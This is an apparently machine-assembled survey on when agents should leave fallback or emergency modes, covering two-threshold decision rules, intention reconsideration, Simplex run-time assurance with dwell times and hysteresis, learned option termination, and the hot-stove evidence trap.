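| 0.10 | Stay | 72 |
| 0.50 | Stay | 40 |
| 0.95 | Stay | 4 |

The test is most useful at the exit threshold, where the agent is closest to indifferent between staying and leaving. An agent can therefore be right to stay, given what it believes, but wrong not to check. Someone who sees an agent stay in the fallback at *p* = 0.10 should ask whether it could easily have found out more.

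An agent in a fallback often has no safe way to tell whether the hazard has passed. For a Cessna pilot who has shut off the power because of an electrical fire, the only direct test is to restore it, which may restart the fire. In other fallbacks, the agent stops receiving evidence about the hazard.

### Bratman on keeping an intention

By the 1980s, philosophers and AI researchers were working on the closely related question of when an agent should reconsider a course of action it has settled on. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared an intention to an interim report. On his view, an intention reflects what the agent now believes, so the agent has no general reason to stick to it if those beliefs turn out to be wrong.

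In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman argues that intentions save people time deliberating and help them coordinate with others and with their own later selves. An intention can do this only if it resists reconsideration, so Bratman treats it as a commitment that the agent leaves alone by default.

Bratman gives the example of someone who has decided to go to the theater instead of a piano concert and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than expected. The higher price is a reason to reconsider, but not always a sufficient one. He asks whether reconsidering would change the person's mind and, if so, whether the improvement would be worth the time and disruption. If it would change their mind but not be worth the trouble, they can reasonably go to the theater, even though they would have chosen differently if they were deciding for the first time.

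The two-threshold example includes such cases. At *p* = 0.07, leaving the fallback costs 90 and staying costs 100, so leaving would save 10. But if working out *p* and planning the return would cost 15, the agent does better to stay without considering whether to leave, even though an observer who already knew *p* would say it should have left.

The agent cannot know which case it is in without doing some of the work it is trying to avoid. Bratman argues that people mostly rely on habits of reconsideration, and that we should judge these habits by their long-run results. A good habit will sometimes keep an agent in a plan it should have dropped, so a single late exit is weak evidence that the agent's habit is bad.

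Bratman limits this defense to agents that do not stop to deliberate. He wants to avoid "rule-worship", which is following a rule for its own sake when one can see that breaking it would be better. But he conjectures that a theory without this limit may suit AI researchers designing a planner with limited resources.

*Strategies, scheduling effects, and the stability of intentions* (1992), a comment published alongside his article, offers a simpler explanation. Any system whose reasoning takes time has to schedule it, and the scheduling alone produces some stability. If so, some delay in leaving a fallback is normal for any agent, and an experimenter should compare that delay with how long the agent takes to make other decisions.

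### Bold and cautious agents

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) had already turned the theory into a design for an artificial agent. The agent ignores options that conflict with its current plan unless they trigger a *filter override*, a built-in list of conditions that justify reconsidering the plan. An override that is too sensitive makes the agent deliberate all the time, so its plans are useless, while one that is not sensitive enough makes it miss important changes.

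The override has to take less computation than the deliberation it replaces. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, points out that it must therefore be an imperfect guide, because a check that always predicted the result of deliberation would make deliberation unnecessary. He proposes that an agent reconsider when a competing option looks good enough on a feature that takes almost no computation to assess. In an emergency mode, that feature might be a smoke detector reading that has stayed clear for a full minute. An agent that uses such a check will sometimes stay in a fallback that deliberation would have ended, and will sometimes deliberate only to conclude that it should stay.

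How readily an agent should reconsider depends partly on how fast the world changes. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested this in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which holes appear and disappear and an agent scores points by reaching them. As Cariani describes the experiments, a *cautious* agent reconsidered at every clock tick, a *bold* agent never reconsidered before finishing its current task, and a third kind reconsidered after a fixed number of ticks. The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time deliberating, while the cautious ones did best when it changed very fast. Cariani prefers to call the bold agents stubborn, and that word also better describes an agent that won't leave an emergency mode.

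In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), Schut and Wooldridge added an agent that decides when to reconsider. Their theory treats deliberation as one more action. The agent estimates how much deliberating would improve its next move and how much it would lose through the delay, and deliberates only if the improvement is greater than the loss.

For Tileworld, they reduced this to a simple test. The agent divides its average distance to all squares by its estimate of how many new holes have appeared since it last deliberated, and keeps going if its target hole is closer than the result. For example, if the average distance is 10 and the agent estimates that two new holes have appeared, the threshold is 5, so it continues toward a hole 4 steps away but reconsiders if the hole is 7 steps away.

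Schut and Wooldridge ran each setting 25 times for 15,000 time steps. They varied the rate of change, from 1 to 80, and the number of steps needed to make a plan. When planning took no steps, the bold agent beat the cautious one up to a rate of about 28, and the cautious agent was ahead at higher rates. The adaptive agent beat both at every rate. When planning took four steps, the cautious agent's score fell most, because it made a new plan before every move. The adaptive agent then scored about the same as the bold one but made far fewer moves.

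Their adaptive agent also became less committed to its plans as planning took longer. They explain that more can change during a longer planning period, so the agent should replan sooner. But the Tileworld test has no term for planning time, although their general theory does. The agent therefore considered the extra holes but not the extra time, whereas the two-threshold rule suggests that an agent should be more willing to stay when changing course takes longer. Cariani doubts that the test estimates the value of deliberating at all, because it ignores how many points each hole is worth and how close the new ones are.

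The Tileworld results are compatible with Tewari's because reconsidering a plan is different from changing it. In Tileworld with free planning, an agent loses nothing by changing its target, so in a fast-moving world it should look often and switch often. In Tewari's model, every change carries a penalty, and when disruptions are frequent the agent has less time to benefit from each change before the next one. This is the effect of a small *n* in the two-threshold rule. In 22 of the 25 cases he computed, more frequent disruptions widened the range in which the agent should carry on unchanged. An agent in a fast-changing emergency may therefore do best to check the hazard often but require strong evidence before leaving the fallback.

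Tileworld has no emergencies, and a bad decision there loses the agent points but never destroys it. The experiments are good evidence that no fixed rate of reconsideration suits every environment, but they provide little evidence about how sure an agent should be before it returns to normal operation.

### Showing that an agent stayed too long

Persistence alone is not an error. To call it one, an observer has to show that it exceeds what the costs justify, and the two-threshold rule gives a way to do this. An agent that stays in the fallback at probability *p* is acting as if leaving costs at least

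*k* ≥ *n*(*c* − *pH*)

In the running example, staying at *p* = 0.02 makes sense only if leaving would cause a loss of at least 80, as much as eight steps in the fallback. The observer can check whether leaving would cause a loss that large, including its effect on other people. If it wouldn't, the agent has stayed too long.

The calculation depends on *p*, which the agent may estimate wrongly. If the evidence supports 0.02 but the agent believes 0.30, staying is right given that belief, but the belief is wrong. An experimenter should therefore ask the agent for its estimate as well as record its mode. The estimate also shows whether the agent failed to notice that the hazard had cleared, or noticed and stayed anyway.

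When the fresh-start control is well matched, switching costs can't explain a history effect, because the fresh agent faces the same losses from staying and from leaving. If the agents that went through the fire stay more often, they must believe something different about the hazard or weigh the same belief differently. If the control is badly matched and the fresh agents began with the power on, even a perfect agent would show a history effect. At *p* = 0.10, it would leave the power on in one group and off in the other.

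An experimenter can also vary how much the agent loses by staying or switching and see whether its choice changes. At *p* = 0.08 in the running example, an agent in the fallback should stay if the choice will last five steps and leave if it will last a hundred. If the agent reports the same *p* in both cases and knows how many steps remain, but stays both times, then it is not staying because of what it would lose by switching.

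## Control systems with proven rules for return

Under the two-threshold rule, the agent decides when to switch modes, so it has to estimate the hazard and its own losses. Control engineers often have a separate program decide when a vehicle or device leaves its normal controller and when it goes back, and they prove that the system stays safe however badly the normal controller behaves.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which a human was the normal controller. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up.

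Some of these systems are latched. Others, which Hobbs and colleagues call unlatched, return control as soon as the vehicle is back in a safe set of states.

### The Simplex architecture

Simplex, a design by Sha and colleagues, has three parts. The *advanced controller* provides the normal policy and may be an unverified neural network. The *baseline controller* provides the fallback and is simple enough for engineers to prove it safe. The *decision module* switches between them.

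At each time step, the advanced controller proposes an action, and the decision module predicts the state the system would be in one step later. If the baseline controller could still keep the system safe from that state, the action goes ahead. If not, the decision module blocks it and the baseline controller takes over.

The baseline controller's *recoverable region* is the set of states from which it can keep the system safe. Suppose a small vehicle's baseline controller only brakes. The vehicle stops from speed *v*, with deceleration *a*, within *v*²/(2*a*). At 2 m/s and 1 m/s², that is 2 m. The vehicle is inside the recoverable region if the nearest wall is 2.5 m ahead and outside it if the wall is 1.5 m ahead, even though it hasn't hit anything yet.

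The safety proof starts with the system inside the region. The decision module allows only actions that keep it there. When the module blocks an action, the baseline controller takes over while the system is still inside the region, and by definition it can keep the system safe from any state in the region. The proof requires no assumptions about the advanced controller, so it holds however badly that controller performs.

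The original design had no rule for switching back to the advanced controller, which stayed disabled until someone re-enabled it by hand (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019, *Neural Simplex Architecture*).

### Why the entry condition can't simply be reversed

A system that leaves fallback mode as soon as the trigger no longer holds may leave too early, because a very brief fallback can be enough to make the trigger false.

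Suppose a car follows another at 2 m/s, can brake at 1 m/s², and must always be able to stop within the gap between them. Its learned controller always commands an acceleration of 1 m/s², and ten times a second the decision module checks whether the car could still stop in time after the next step. With a gap of 2.1 m, accelerating would bring the car to 2.1 m/s, and it would then need about 2.2 m to stop. The baseline controller therefore takes over and brakes. A tenth of a second later, the car is moving at 1.9 m/s. Accelerating back to 2 m/s now passes the check, because the car could stop in 2 m, so the learned controller regains control. On the next step, its command would again bring the car to 2.1 m/s, so the baseline controller takes over. If the other car keeps moving at 2 m/s, the mode changes at every step for about two seconds.

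One remedy is to make the condition for leaving the fallback stricter than the condition for entering it. Phan and colleagues simulated a small rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At that speed, their decision module switches from the learned controller to the baseline controller, which serves as the fallback, if the next step would bring the nearest obstacle within 0.41 m. It switches back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The extra 0.4 m is the distance the rover covers in five time steps at top speed. Because of this deliberate hysteresis, a rover 0.6 m from an obstacle is under the learned controller if it has just arrived from open ground, and under the baseline controller if it has just braked.

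A stricter exit condition also requires a more capable fallback. If the rover's baseline controller only braked, the rover could stop 0.3 m from an obstacle and never meet the exit condition. Phan and colleagues' controller therefore stops the rover, turns it to a random safe heading, and drives it until the exit condition holds.

Another remedy is a look-ahead, in which the decision module simulates the learned controller for some number of steps and returns control only if the trigger would not fire in that time. In the car example, a look-ahead of one second would keep the baseline controller braking for 0.8 seconds, until the car had slowed to 1.2 m/s. The learned controller could then drive for 1.1 seconds before the next trigger. Phan and colleagues found that the exact length of the look-ahead or width of the margin made little difference in their experiments.

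(Their general formula for the margin contains a slip. It requires the *farthest* state that would set off the trigger to be more than some distance away, which is nearly always true. The nearest such state is the one that matters, and the rover's rule correctly uses the nearest obstacle.)

*Dynamic Simplex* (Luo et al., 2023) treats the return as a planning problem. A quick check of the immediate situation triggers the fallback. A planner then calculates over a longer horizon, while the system runs, when to leave it, balancing safety against performance.

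In Simplex, the choice of exit condition does not affect safety, provided that control never returns while the trigger holds. The decision module keeps checking every action after the return, so returning too early only causes another switch. The Cessna pilot lacks this protection, because if restoring the power restarts the fire, switching it off again may not put the fire out.

### Minimum time between switches

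Switching too quickly between two controllers can make a system unstable, even if each controller is stable on its own, because each switch can disturb the system before the previous disturbance has died down. Engineers prevent this by requiring the system to stay in each mode for a minimum time, called the dwell time.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses a dwell time for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its planned path. A controller trained by reinforcement learning drives the robot, with a conventional path-following controller as the fallback. The learned controller regains control only if its next action would keep the robot in the safe region and at least the dwell time *T* has passed since the fallback began. The wait applies only to leaving the fallback, because a robot that had to wait before entering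 it could leave the recoverable region in the meantime.

A fixed wait can hold the robot in the fallback even after the robot has recovered. An *average dwell time* is more flexible. It allows at most *N*₀ + *t*/*τ* switches in any period of length *t*, where *τ* is the average dwell time and *N*₀ is an allowance for bursts. With *τ* = 2 seconds and *N*₀ = 3, a system may switch up to eight times in ten seconds, some in quick succession.

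### Retraining the controller during the fallback

If the learned controller gets control back unchanged, it may repeat the same mistake. Phan and colleagues therefore retrain it while the baseline controller runs the system. The learned controller keeps proposing actions, which have no effect on the real system. A simulator predicts what each action would have done, and the training algorithm penalizes those that would have set off the trigger. For the rover, the penalty is 20,000 points, compared with a reward of 10,000 for reaching the target.

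They ran the rover from 10,000 random starting positions. The fallback started in 456 of those runs and lasted 70,974 time steps in total, with one training update per step. They then tested four versions of the learned controller from the same 1,000 starting positions, with no fallback to rescue it:

| Training updates during fallback | Runs that set off the trigger | Runs that timed out | Runs that reached the target |
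|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

Continuing the original training for 3 million more samples helped less than these 71,000 updates, probably because the updates concentrated on situations where the controller was failing. The improvement was less steady than Phan and colleagues suggest. More runs timed out after 20,000 and 50,000 updates than before any retraining, perhaps because the controller learned to keep away from obstacles before it learned to get around them. A designer who returned control at either point would have had a safer controller that was more likely to get stuck.

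Phan and colleagues' other main experiment simulated an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Nothing in the device can counteract an overdose, so its fallback is to switch off the pump. Control returns to the learned controller if the trigger would not fire in the next ten steps. The researchers deliberately undertrained this controller, and the fallback started in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. When both controllers were tested without the fallback, the original reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs and the retrained one in none. The improvement is large partly because the original controller performed so poorly.

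What a controller learns from being overridden depends on its training data. Phan and colleagues used two standard learning algorithms to train controllers to balance a simulated pendulum. In one version, whenever the controller proposed an unrecoverable action, they substituted the baseline controller's action and trained on that instead. In the other, they kept the bad action in the training data with a penalty and ended the run safely. They then tested each controller from 1,000 starting positions, stopping a run if the controller proposed an unrecoverable action. With either algorithm, the controller trained on substituted actions failed in every run, and the one trained on penalized actions failed in none. This may be because the controllers trained on substituted actions were not trained on the consequences of their own mistakes. Phan and colleagues report only one training run for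 each combination of algorithm and version.

Retraining also changes what reversion means, because the controller that takes over after the fallback is no longer the one that lost control. Comparing the retrained controller with a fresh start using the original one would therefore show an effect of history, which in these experiments was mostly an improvement.

### Returning in stages

A driverless car may have several levels of fallback, and it can return to normal control one level at a time. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) presents such a system for a car that must cross several lanes and stop at a chosen point on the shoulder. The normal controller is an experimental planner from Mazda. The first fallback gets the car safely to the stopping point, provided the other vehicles keep constant speeds. If they don't,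 a second fallback only prevents collisions and no longer brings the car to the stopping point.

Eberhart and colleagues describe two-way switching in a car as a sequence in which the normal program runs while one condition holds, then the fallback runs while another holds, and so on in turn. A proof that the whole sequence is safe must cover the switches as well as each program. Whenever the normal program stops, the car must be in a state from which the fallback is safe, and whenever the fallback stops, it must be in a state from which the normal program may start. They also require larger safety margins for returning to the normal program than for continuing it, which keeps the car from switching back and forth at the boundary.

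However, this doesn't prove that the car ever finishes, because it could keep switching between modes forever. They offer two ways to rule that out. One is a counter that allows a fixed number of returns, after which the car stays in the fallback. The other is a timer that makes each fallback last a minimum time and forbids any return after a deadline. Both guarantee that the switching stops because they eventually make the fallback permanent, even if the hazard later clears. In exchange for that guarantee, the designer accepts that the car may stay in the fallback longer than it needs to.

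Two of their simulations show why an agent should reconsider its plan when it returns from a fallback. In both, the car was speeding up to merge in front of another vehicle when a vehicle ahead braked. The collision-avoiding fallback took over and slowed the car down. In the first simulation, the vehicle ahead braked for half a second. When control went back to the first fallback, the original plan was still safe, and the car merged in front. In the second, the vehicle ahead braked for two seconds, and by then merging in front was no longer safe. The first fallback chose a new plan, and the car merged behind the other vehicle. The car reached its stopping point both times.

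Eberhart and colleagues report no collisions in any of their simulations. However, they chose these two as notable examples and don't say how often the car reached the stopping point when other vehicles braked.

### When the model doesn't match the machine

All of these proofs depend on a model of how the system moves. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this dependence matters on a real robot, again with a limit of 1 m from the path.

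Their design is meant to avoid unnecessary fallbacks. The positions from which a fallback controller can recover depend on how sharply the path bends, and the region that is safe for every possible bend is small. They therefore calculate a separate safe region for each range of curvature in advance. While driving, the robot considers only the curvatures it is about to meet, so the learned controller can stay in control for longer. The robot can also choose between a slow fallback controller, which can recover from more positions, and a faster one.

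The paper replaces the fixed dwell time with a test of whether the robot has recovered. A single number *V* combines the robot's distance from the path with its error in heading, and the learned controller regains control when *V* falls below a set threshold. The paper argues that this makes a dwell time unnecessary, because *V* keeps falling under the fallback controller whichever way the path bends. But the mathematical result it relies on requires *V* to fall under both controllers, and the paper doesn't show that *V* falls under the learned one, so the robot's safety after a return depends on the trigger.

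In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, the robot never strayed more than 0.982 m from the path. The decision module looked only one step ahead, or 0.05 seconds. On the real robot, with deliberately injected faults, that was nowhere near enough. The table combines their results for three degrees of curvature and three arrangements of fallback controllers:

| Look-ahead before entering the fallback | Fallbacks | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest distance from the path |
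|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.50 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The equations leave out wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond, so the real robot was often outside the recoverable region by the time the fallback began. Jäger and colleagues fixed this by trial and error, lengthening the look-ahead until the violations stopped. The longer look-ahead works well in their tests, but they can no longer use the proof to explain why.

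All three violations at 0.50 seconds happened when the robot had both fallback controllers available and switched to the faster one while still recovering. In effect, the robot made a partial return too early, although the decision module had checked that the switch was safe according to the model.

Jäger and colleagues also tested a neural network that had learned to drive from human demonstrations. In three runs on an urban track, with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the fallback started about once per run, lasted at most 1.05 seconds, and kept the robot within 0.41 m of the path. They left out fallbacks at the start and end of the route, which they attribute to breaks in the path data. The result is encouraging, but three runs are too few to estimate how often the return would fail.

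### Agents that choose their own mode

In these designs, a separate program decides when the fallback ends, and the learned controller has no influence on that decision. They are good evidence that a system can return safely under this arrangement when engineers can model how it moves, but they provide little evidence about how a learned agent would decide for itself. Sensors can also easily measure the exit conditions, such as the distance to an obstacle, whereas a software agent investigating an intrusion has no equivalent sensor.

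Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, consider an AI agent that chooses between controllers itself and adjusts them as it goes. They ask how often it can switch before it makes the system unstable. Suppose that under each controller, a measure of the system's distance from its target shrinks at a rate of at least *γ*, and that each switch can multiply the measure by up to *ν*. The system is stable if the average dwell time satisfies

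*τ* > ln *ν* / (*γ* − *Lρ* − *βd*)

Here *ρ* is how fast the agent adjusts its controllers, *d* is the total delay in its decisions, and *L* and *β* are how sensitive the system is to *ρ* and *d* respectively. An agent that adjusts its controllers faster or takes longer to decide must therefore switch less often.

In their simulated example, *γ* is 0.609 and *ν* is 2.2, so an agent with no adjustments or delay needs an average of 1.3 seconds between switches. With the modest rate of adjustment in their stable example, it needs 1.6 seconds, and a delay of 0.03 seconds raises that to 1.9. If the delay reaches about 0.24 seconds, the denominator falls to zero even with no adjustments, and no dwell time satisfies the condition. A language model that reasons before acting would often take longer than 0.24 seconds. Slower systems would tolerate longer delays, and a system that fails the condition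 may still be stable, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Eslami and Yu suggest enforcing the dwell time with two thresholds. The agent calculates a score and switches to one controller when the score rises above *h* and to the other when it falls below −*h*. If the score can change by at most *M* per second, at least 2*h*/*M* seconds must pass between switches. With *h* = 0.5 and *M* = 0.2, the minimum is five seconds. Unlike the previous section's two thresholds, which came from the cost of switching, these would be needed even if switching cost nothing.

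Their simulations support the basic bound, since the system became unstable when the dwell time fell to roughly 1.2 to 1.35 seconds, close to the predicted 1.3. Their demonstration of all the effects together is less informative because, in the unstable case, they increased the adjustment rate enough to break the condition by itself. The run therefore doesn't show that the short dwell time caused the instability.

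None of the simulations includes a language model, and Eslami and Yu acknowledge that it may be hard to establish values such as *L* for one. The bound limits how often an agent switches but does not ensure that it is in the right mode, so an agent that entered its fallback once and never left would satisfy it.

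## Why a trained agent may fail to leave

In most of the control systems described above, engineers wrote the rule that ends the fallback. An agent that controls its own modes has to learn from rewards when to leave one, and that learning can go wrong even if the agent reconsiders its mode at every step.

### Options and interruption

Reinforcement learning usually treats behavior as a series of single actions. To represent a mode that lasts, researchers use *options*, a framework that Sutton, Precup and Singh set out in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (1999). An option has a policy for choosing actions, a set of states in which the agent may start it, and a termination condition β, which gives, for each state, the probability that the option ends there. For example, an option for opening a door can start only where there is a door and ends when the door is open.

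A fallback fits this definition. Its policy is the cautious behavior, the agent may start it where the trigger holds, and β is the exit condition. If β is zero everywhere, the fallback is latched. The framework allows for hysteresis because the agent's next action depends on which option it is running as well as on the state.

In the 1999 framework, β comes with the option. If it is too strict, an agent that always runs its options to the end will stay in them too long. Sutton and colleagues show that the agent can correct this by comparing two estimates: *Q*(*s*, *o*), the total reward it expects if it continues option *o* from state *s* until the option ends, and *V*(*s*), the total reward it expects if it chooses again among its options. At each step, it interrupts the current option if *Q*(*s*, *o*) < *V*(*s*).

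They prove that an agent that does this gets at least as much expected reward from every state as one that runs each option to its end, and strictly more from any state where an interruption might follow. The proof first considers an agent that interrupts once and then runs every later option to its end. The interruption cannot lower its expected reward, because the agent interrupts only when switching has a higher expected value than continuing. Applying the same argument to every later interruption gives the result.

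In one example, an agent crosses a map using seven controllers, each of which heads straight for a landmark. The best route that runs each controller to its end takes 600 steps. When the agent can interrupt a controller partway, it cuts the corners and takes 474 steps, compared with 425 for the best possible route.

The guarantee holds only if the values are right. Suppose the agent from the two-threshold example is in its fallback and estimates a 0.30 probability that the hazard persists, when the true probability is 0.02. Staying for ten steps gives a loss of 100. The expected loss from leaving is 40, but the agent estimates it as 320. Even if it compares the two options at every step, it will stay every time.

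### Learned termination and the cost of switching

Later researchers trained the termination condition too, using a method called option-critic. *When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) explains that training makes an option more likely to end in states where another choice is worth more, and less likely to end where the current option is worth more. In the paper's Atari games, however, the agents soon learned to end every option after a single step.

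*When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) studies a version of training that compares the current option with the best one available. The current option can match the best but never beat it, so each update either raises the termination probability or leaves it unchanged. Training for reward alone therefore pushes these agents to leave options too readily rather than get stuck in them.

Harb and colleagues' remedy is a *deliberation cost*, η, which the agent pays whenever it ends an option. The agent then keeps its current option unless the alternative is better by more than η. This has the same effect as the switching cost *k* in the two-threshold rule, although they introduce it to represent the computation needed to choose again. These are their final scores on four games when training counts only the immediate cost of each switch:

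| Deliberation cost η | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

A moderate switching penalty helped in every game, but raising it from 0.02 to 0.03 lowered every score. The right penalty depends on the size of the rewards, because one that is trivial in one game can outweigh every difference between options in another. When the agents also counted future switching penalties, the scores were erratic, ranging from 0 to 19,745 on Hero.

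The clearest sign that such a penalty can hold an agent in a mode too long comes from *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026), in which agents were trained to find a goal in a grid of four rooms. Agents with no switching penalty kept each option for about 1.5 steps and reached the goal in 27 steps. Agents with a penalty that was largest for short-lived options kept each option for 27 steps on average and took 69 steps to reach the goal.

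Ammoura and colleagues propose a penalty for switching that equals the amount by which the current option beats the best alternative, or zero if the current option is no longer the best. They tested this in Pinball, a simulation in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles, and moved the goal after 250 episodes. In the next ten episodes, agents with the new penalty reached the goal 52% of the time, compared with 18% for agents with a fixed penalty and 15% for those with the duration-based penalty.

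The difference was large, but so was the spread among the ten runs of each method (a standard deviation of 27 points for the new cost and 38 for the fixed one). Ammoura and colleagues also didn't test an agent with no switching cost in this task, so the experiment doesn't show that the fixed cost slowed the other agents down. All the agents had to learn a new route, which is harder than going back to a policy they already know.

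If an agent's value estimates are accurate, this penalty on switching never keeps it in an option that has become even slightly worse than another. That is the right behavior if switching is free. If it isn't, a fixed penalty of the right size would keep the agent from switching when the gain is too small.

### The evidence trap

An agent with sensible switching costs can still stay forever if avoiding the hazard also stops it from observing the hazard. Suppose the agent enters the fallback at *p* = 0.30 and then receives no information about whether the hazard is still there. If it knows that the hazard clears with probability 0.05 per step, its estimate after *n* steps is

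*p*ₙ = 0.30 × 0.95ⁿ

The agent's belief that the hazard remains is 0.083 after 25 steps and 0.079 after 26. With the exit threshold of 0.08 from the two-threshold example, the agent leaves after 26 steps without having observed anything. An agent that doesn't model the hazard clearing keeps its belief at 0.30 and never leaves. Nothing it observes in the fallback contradicts that belief, because its observations are the same whether or not the hazard has gone.

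| What the agent assumes about the hazard | When it leaves |
|---|---|
| Clears with probability 0.05 per step | After 26 steps |
| Clears with probability 0.01 per step | After 132 steps |
| Clears with probability 0.05 per step, returns with probability 0.005 | Never, because *p* settles at about 0.09 |
| Never clears | Never, because *p* stays at 0.30 |

The agent in the third row may be entirely right about the hazard. Waiting alone will never make it sure enough to leave, so it needs a way to check whether conditions have changed.

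Dogs can behave as if they were in this trap. In the early 1950s, the psychologists Richard Solomon and Lyman Wynne gave dogs a signal, followed by a strong electric shock unless the dog jumped over a barrier in time. The dogs learned to jump at the signal, and many kept jumping long after the experimenters had turned the shocks off. A dog that always jumps in time has the same experience whether the shock is on or off, so it gets no evidence that the shocks have stopped. The dogs may also have kept jumping because the signal still frightened them.

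Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call a more general version the *hot stove effect*. They suggest that the ordinary process of repeating what has worked can produce risk aversion and resistance to change, which people often attribute to character or culture. Denrell describes the mechanism in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. A learner that overestimates an alternative discovers the error because it keeps choosing that alternative, but a learner that underestimates one stops choosing it and so never discovers the error.

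In an invented example, a risky action gains 3 or loses 1 with equal probability, and a safe action always gives 0. The risky action is better, with an average gain of 1. A learner tries it and keeps choosing it until its average result falls below 0. Half of such learners lose on the first try and never return. A few more give up after later losses, so about 54% end up permanently avoiding the better action, though none of them is averse to risk or has miscalculated an average. Denrell extends the theory to learners that choose a disliked alternative less often, rather than never, so an agent that occasionally leaves its fallback can still be too pessimistic about leaving.

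Liu and Jing found a similar failure inside trained options. Standard option-critic settings in the four-rooms task multiply each learning signal by 250 before it affects the choice of action. A single update can therefore raise an action's probability from 25% to over 99.9%, even if the action looks better than average by only 0.032 on a task where the goal is worth 1. The agent then hardly ever tries anything else in that state, and further training barely changes its choice. In a typical option, this had locked the agent onto a wrong action in about three-fifths of states. The causes were extreme settings and too little exploration, and the task involved no hazard.

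Liu and Jing also prove that a termination rule can keep an agent from exploring. Suppose the part of the agent that chooses options would pick a neglected one, but the termination rule ends the current option only if its estimated value is no higher than the estimated value of choosing again. While the current option looks better, the agent does not choose again, so the neglected option keeps its low estimate. In the worst case, the agent's total loss grows in proportion to the number of steps *T*. If the agent ended every option at every step, the loss would grow only with the logarithm of *T*. However, they also give a case where the same rule helps by preventing the agent from trying an option that really is worse.

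### What testing costs

The usual remedy is for the agent to test occasionally whether the hazard is still there. Suppose the agent has just confirmed that the hazard is present, and that it clears with probability 0.05 per step, as before. Each step in the fallback costs 10, and each test is harmless and accurate but costs 30. If the agent tests every *m* steps and leaves when a test finds nothing, its expected loss before it leaves is

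(10*m* + 30) / (1 − 0.95ᵐ)

| Steps between tests | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 800 |
| 5 | 354 |
| 10 | 324 |
| 20 | 359 |
| 40 | 493 |

An agent that knew as soon as the hazard cleared, without having to test for it, would lose 200. The best schedule here is to test about every ten steps, and testing at every step does worse than testing every forty.

An agent can remain in fallback mode even after testing for a hazard if its model doesn't allow for the hazard going away. If the test finds the hazard, the agent's estimated probability of the hazard rises to 1 and stays there, so it assigns no value to testing again. Either the agent's model has to include the chance that the hazard goes away, or the designer has to schedule tests regardless of the agent's estimate.

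Designers can also do some of the testing during training, when mistakes may be harmless. Liu and Jing trained agents for 500 episodes, then split each run into two copies. One continued as before, and the other took a random action 10% of the time. They then tested both copies without those random actions. Among agents with a single option, the copies that had explored reached the goal in 55.4 steps, compared with 306.7 for the copies that had continued as before, and all 350 of these runs improved. With eight options, exploration made the result slightly worse, 60.4 steps instead of 56.4, because these agents usually already had a good option in each state.

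That remedy works when the designer knows which alternatives to try and can afford the failures.

### An internal state that lags behind

A trained agent can also carry its history in an internal state. *Minimal Computational Preconditions for Subjective Perspective in Artificial Agents* (Pae, 2026) studied this in a grid with three zones that differed only in how noisy the agent's observations were. Without external reward, the agent learned to spend nearly all its time in the least noisy zone. Pae then swapped the noise levels of that zone and the noisiest one every 40 steps.

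The agent had a slowly changing internal state and a faster policy that used it. Pae reduced the internal state to one number, its position on the line between its averages under the two noise arrangements. This number rose gradually after a switch in one direction and fell gradually after a switch in the other, which Pae describes as directional hysteresis. The policy's *entropy*, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices among actions, hardly differed between the two directions.

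This is some evidence that an agent's internal state can lag while a measure of its behavior does not. However, Pae designed the state to change slowly, by mixing each new value with the old one and penalizing rapid changes during training. A simple running average of the noise would also climb after one switch and fall after the other. The results come from five training runs, and Pae leaves it to future work to test whether changing the internal state directly changes behavior.

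Entropy is also a poor way to tell whether the agent has left its old behavior. The two arrangements are mirror images, so an agent that wrongly kept heading for the formerly quiet zone could have the same entropy as one that headed for the newly quiet zone. The time spent in each zone after the arrangements switch would be a better measure. The task has no emergency mode, so it can't show whether an agent would stay in one too long.

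### Handing control to an expert and taking it back

When an agent hands control to a human or a more capable system as a fallback, it may have to decide when to take control back. *Transfer-of-control strategies* set a time limit for this. In the notation of *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011), H(5)A means that the agent asks a human to decide, waits up to five units of time, and then takes the decision back. The agent chooses the strategy with the highest expected benefit, so it can ask a capable person who may not answer. But it takes the decision back when the time runs out, whether or not it has become better able to decide.

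In *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), a robot learns a task by imitating a supervisor. It hands over control when it predicts that its action would differ from the supervisor's by more than a set amount. While the supervisor is in control, the robot keeps comparing the supervisor's actions with those it would have taken. It takes control back only when the difference falls below a second, lower threshold.

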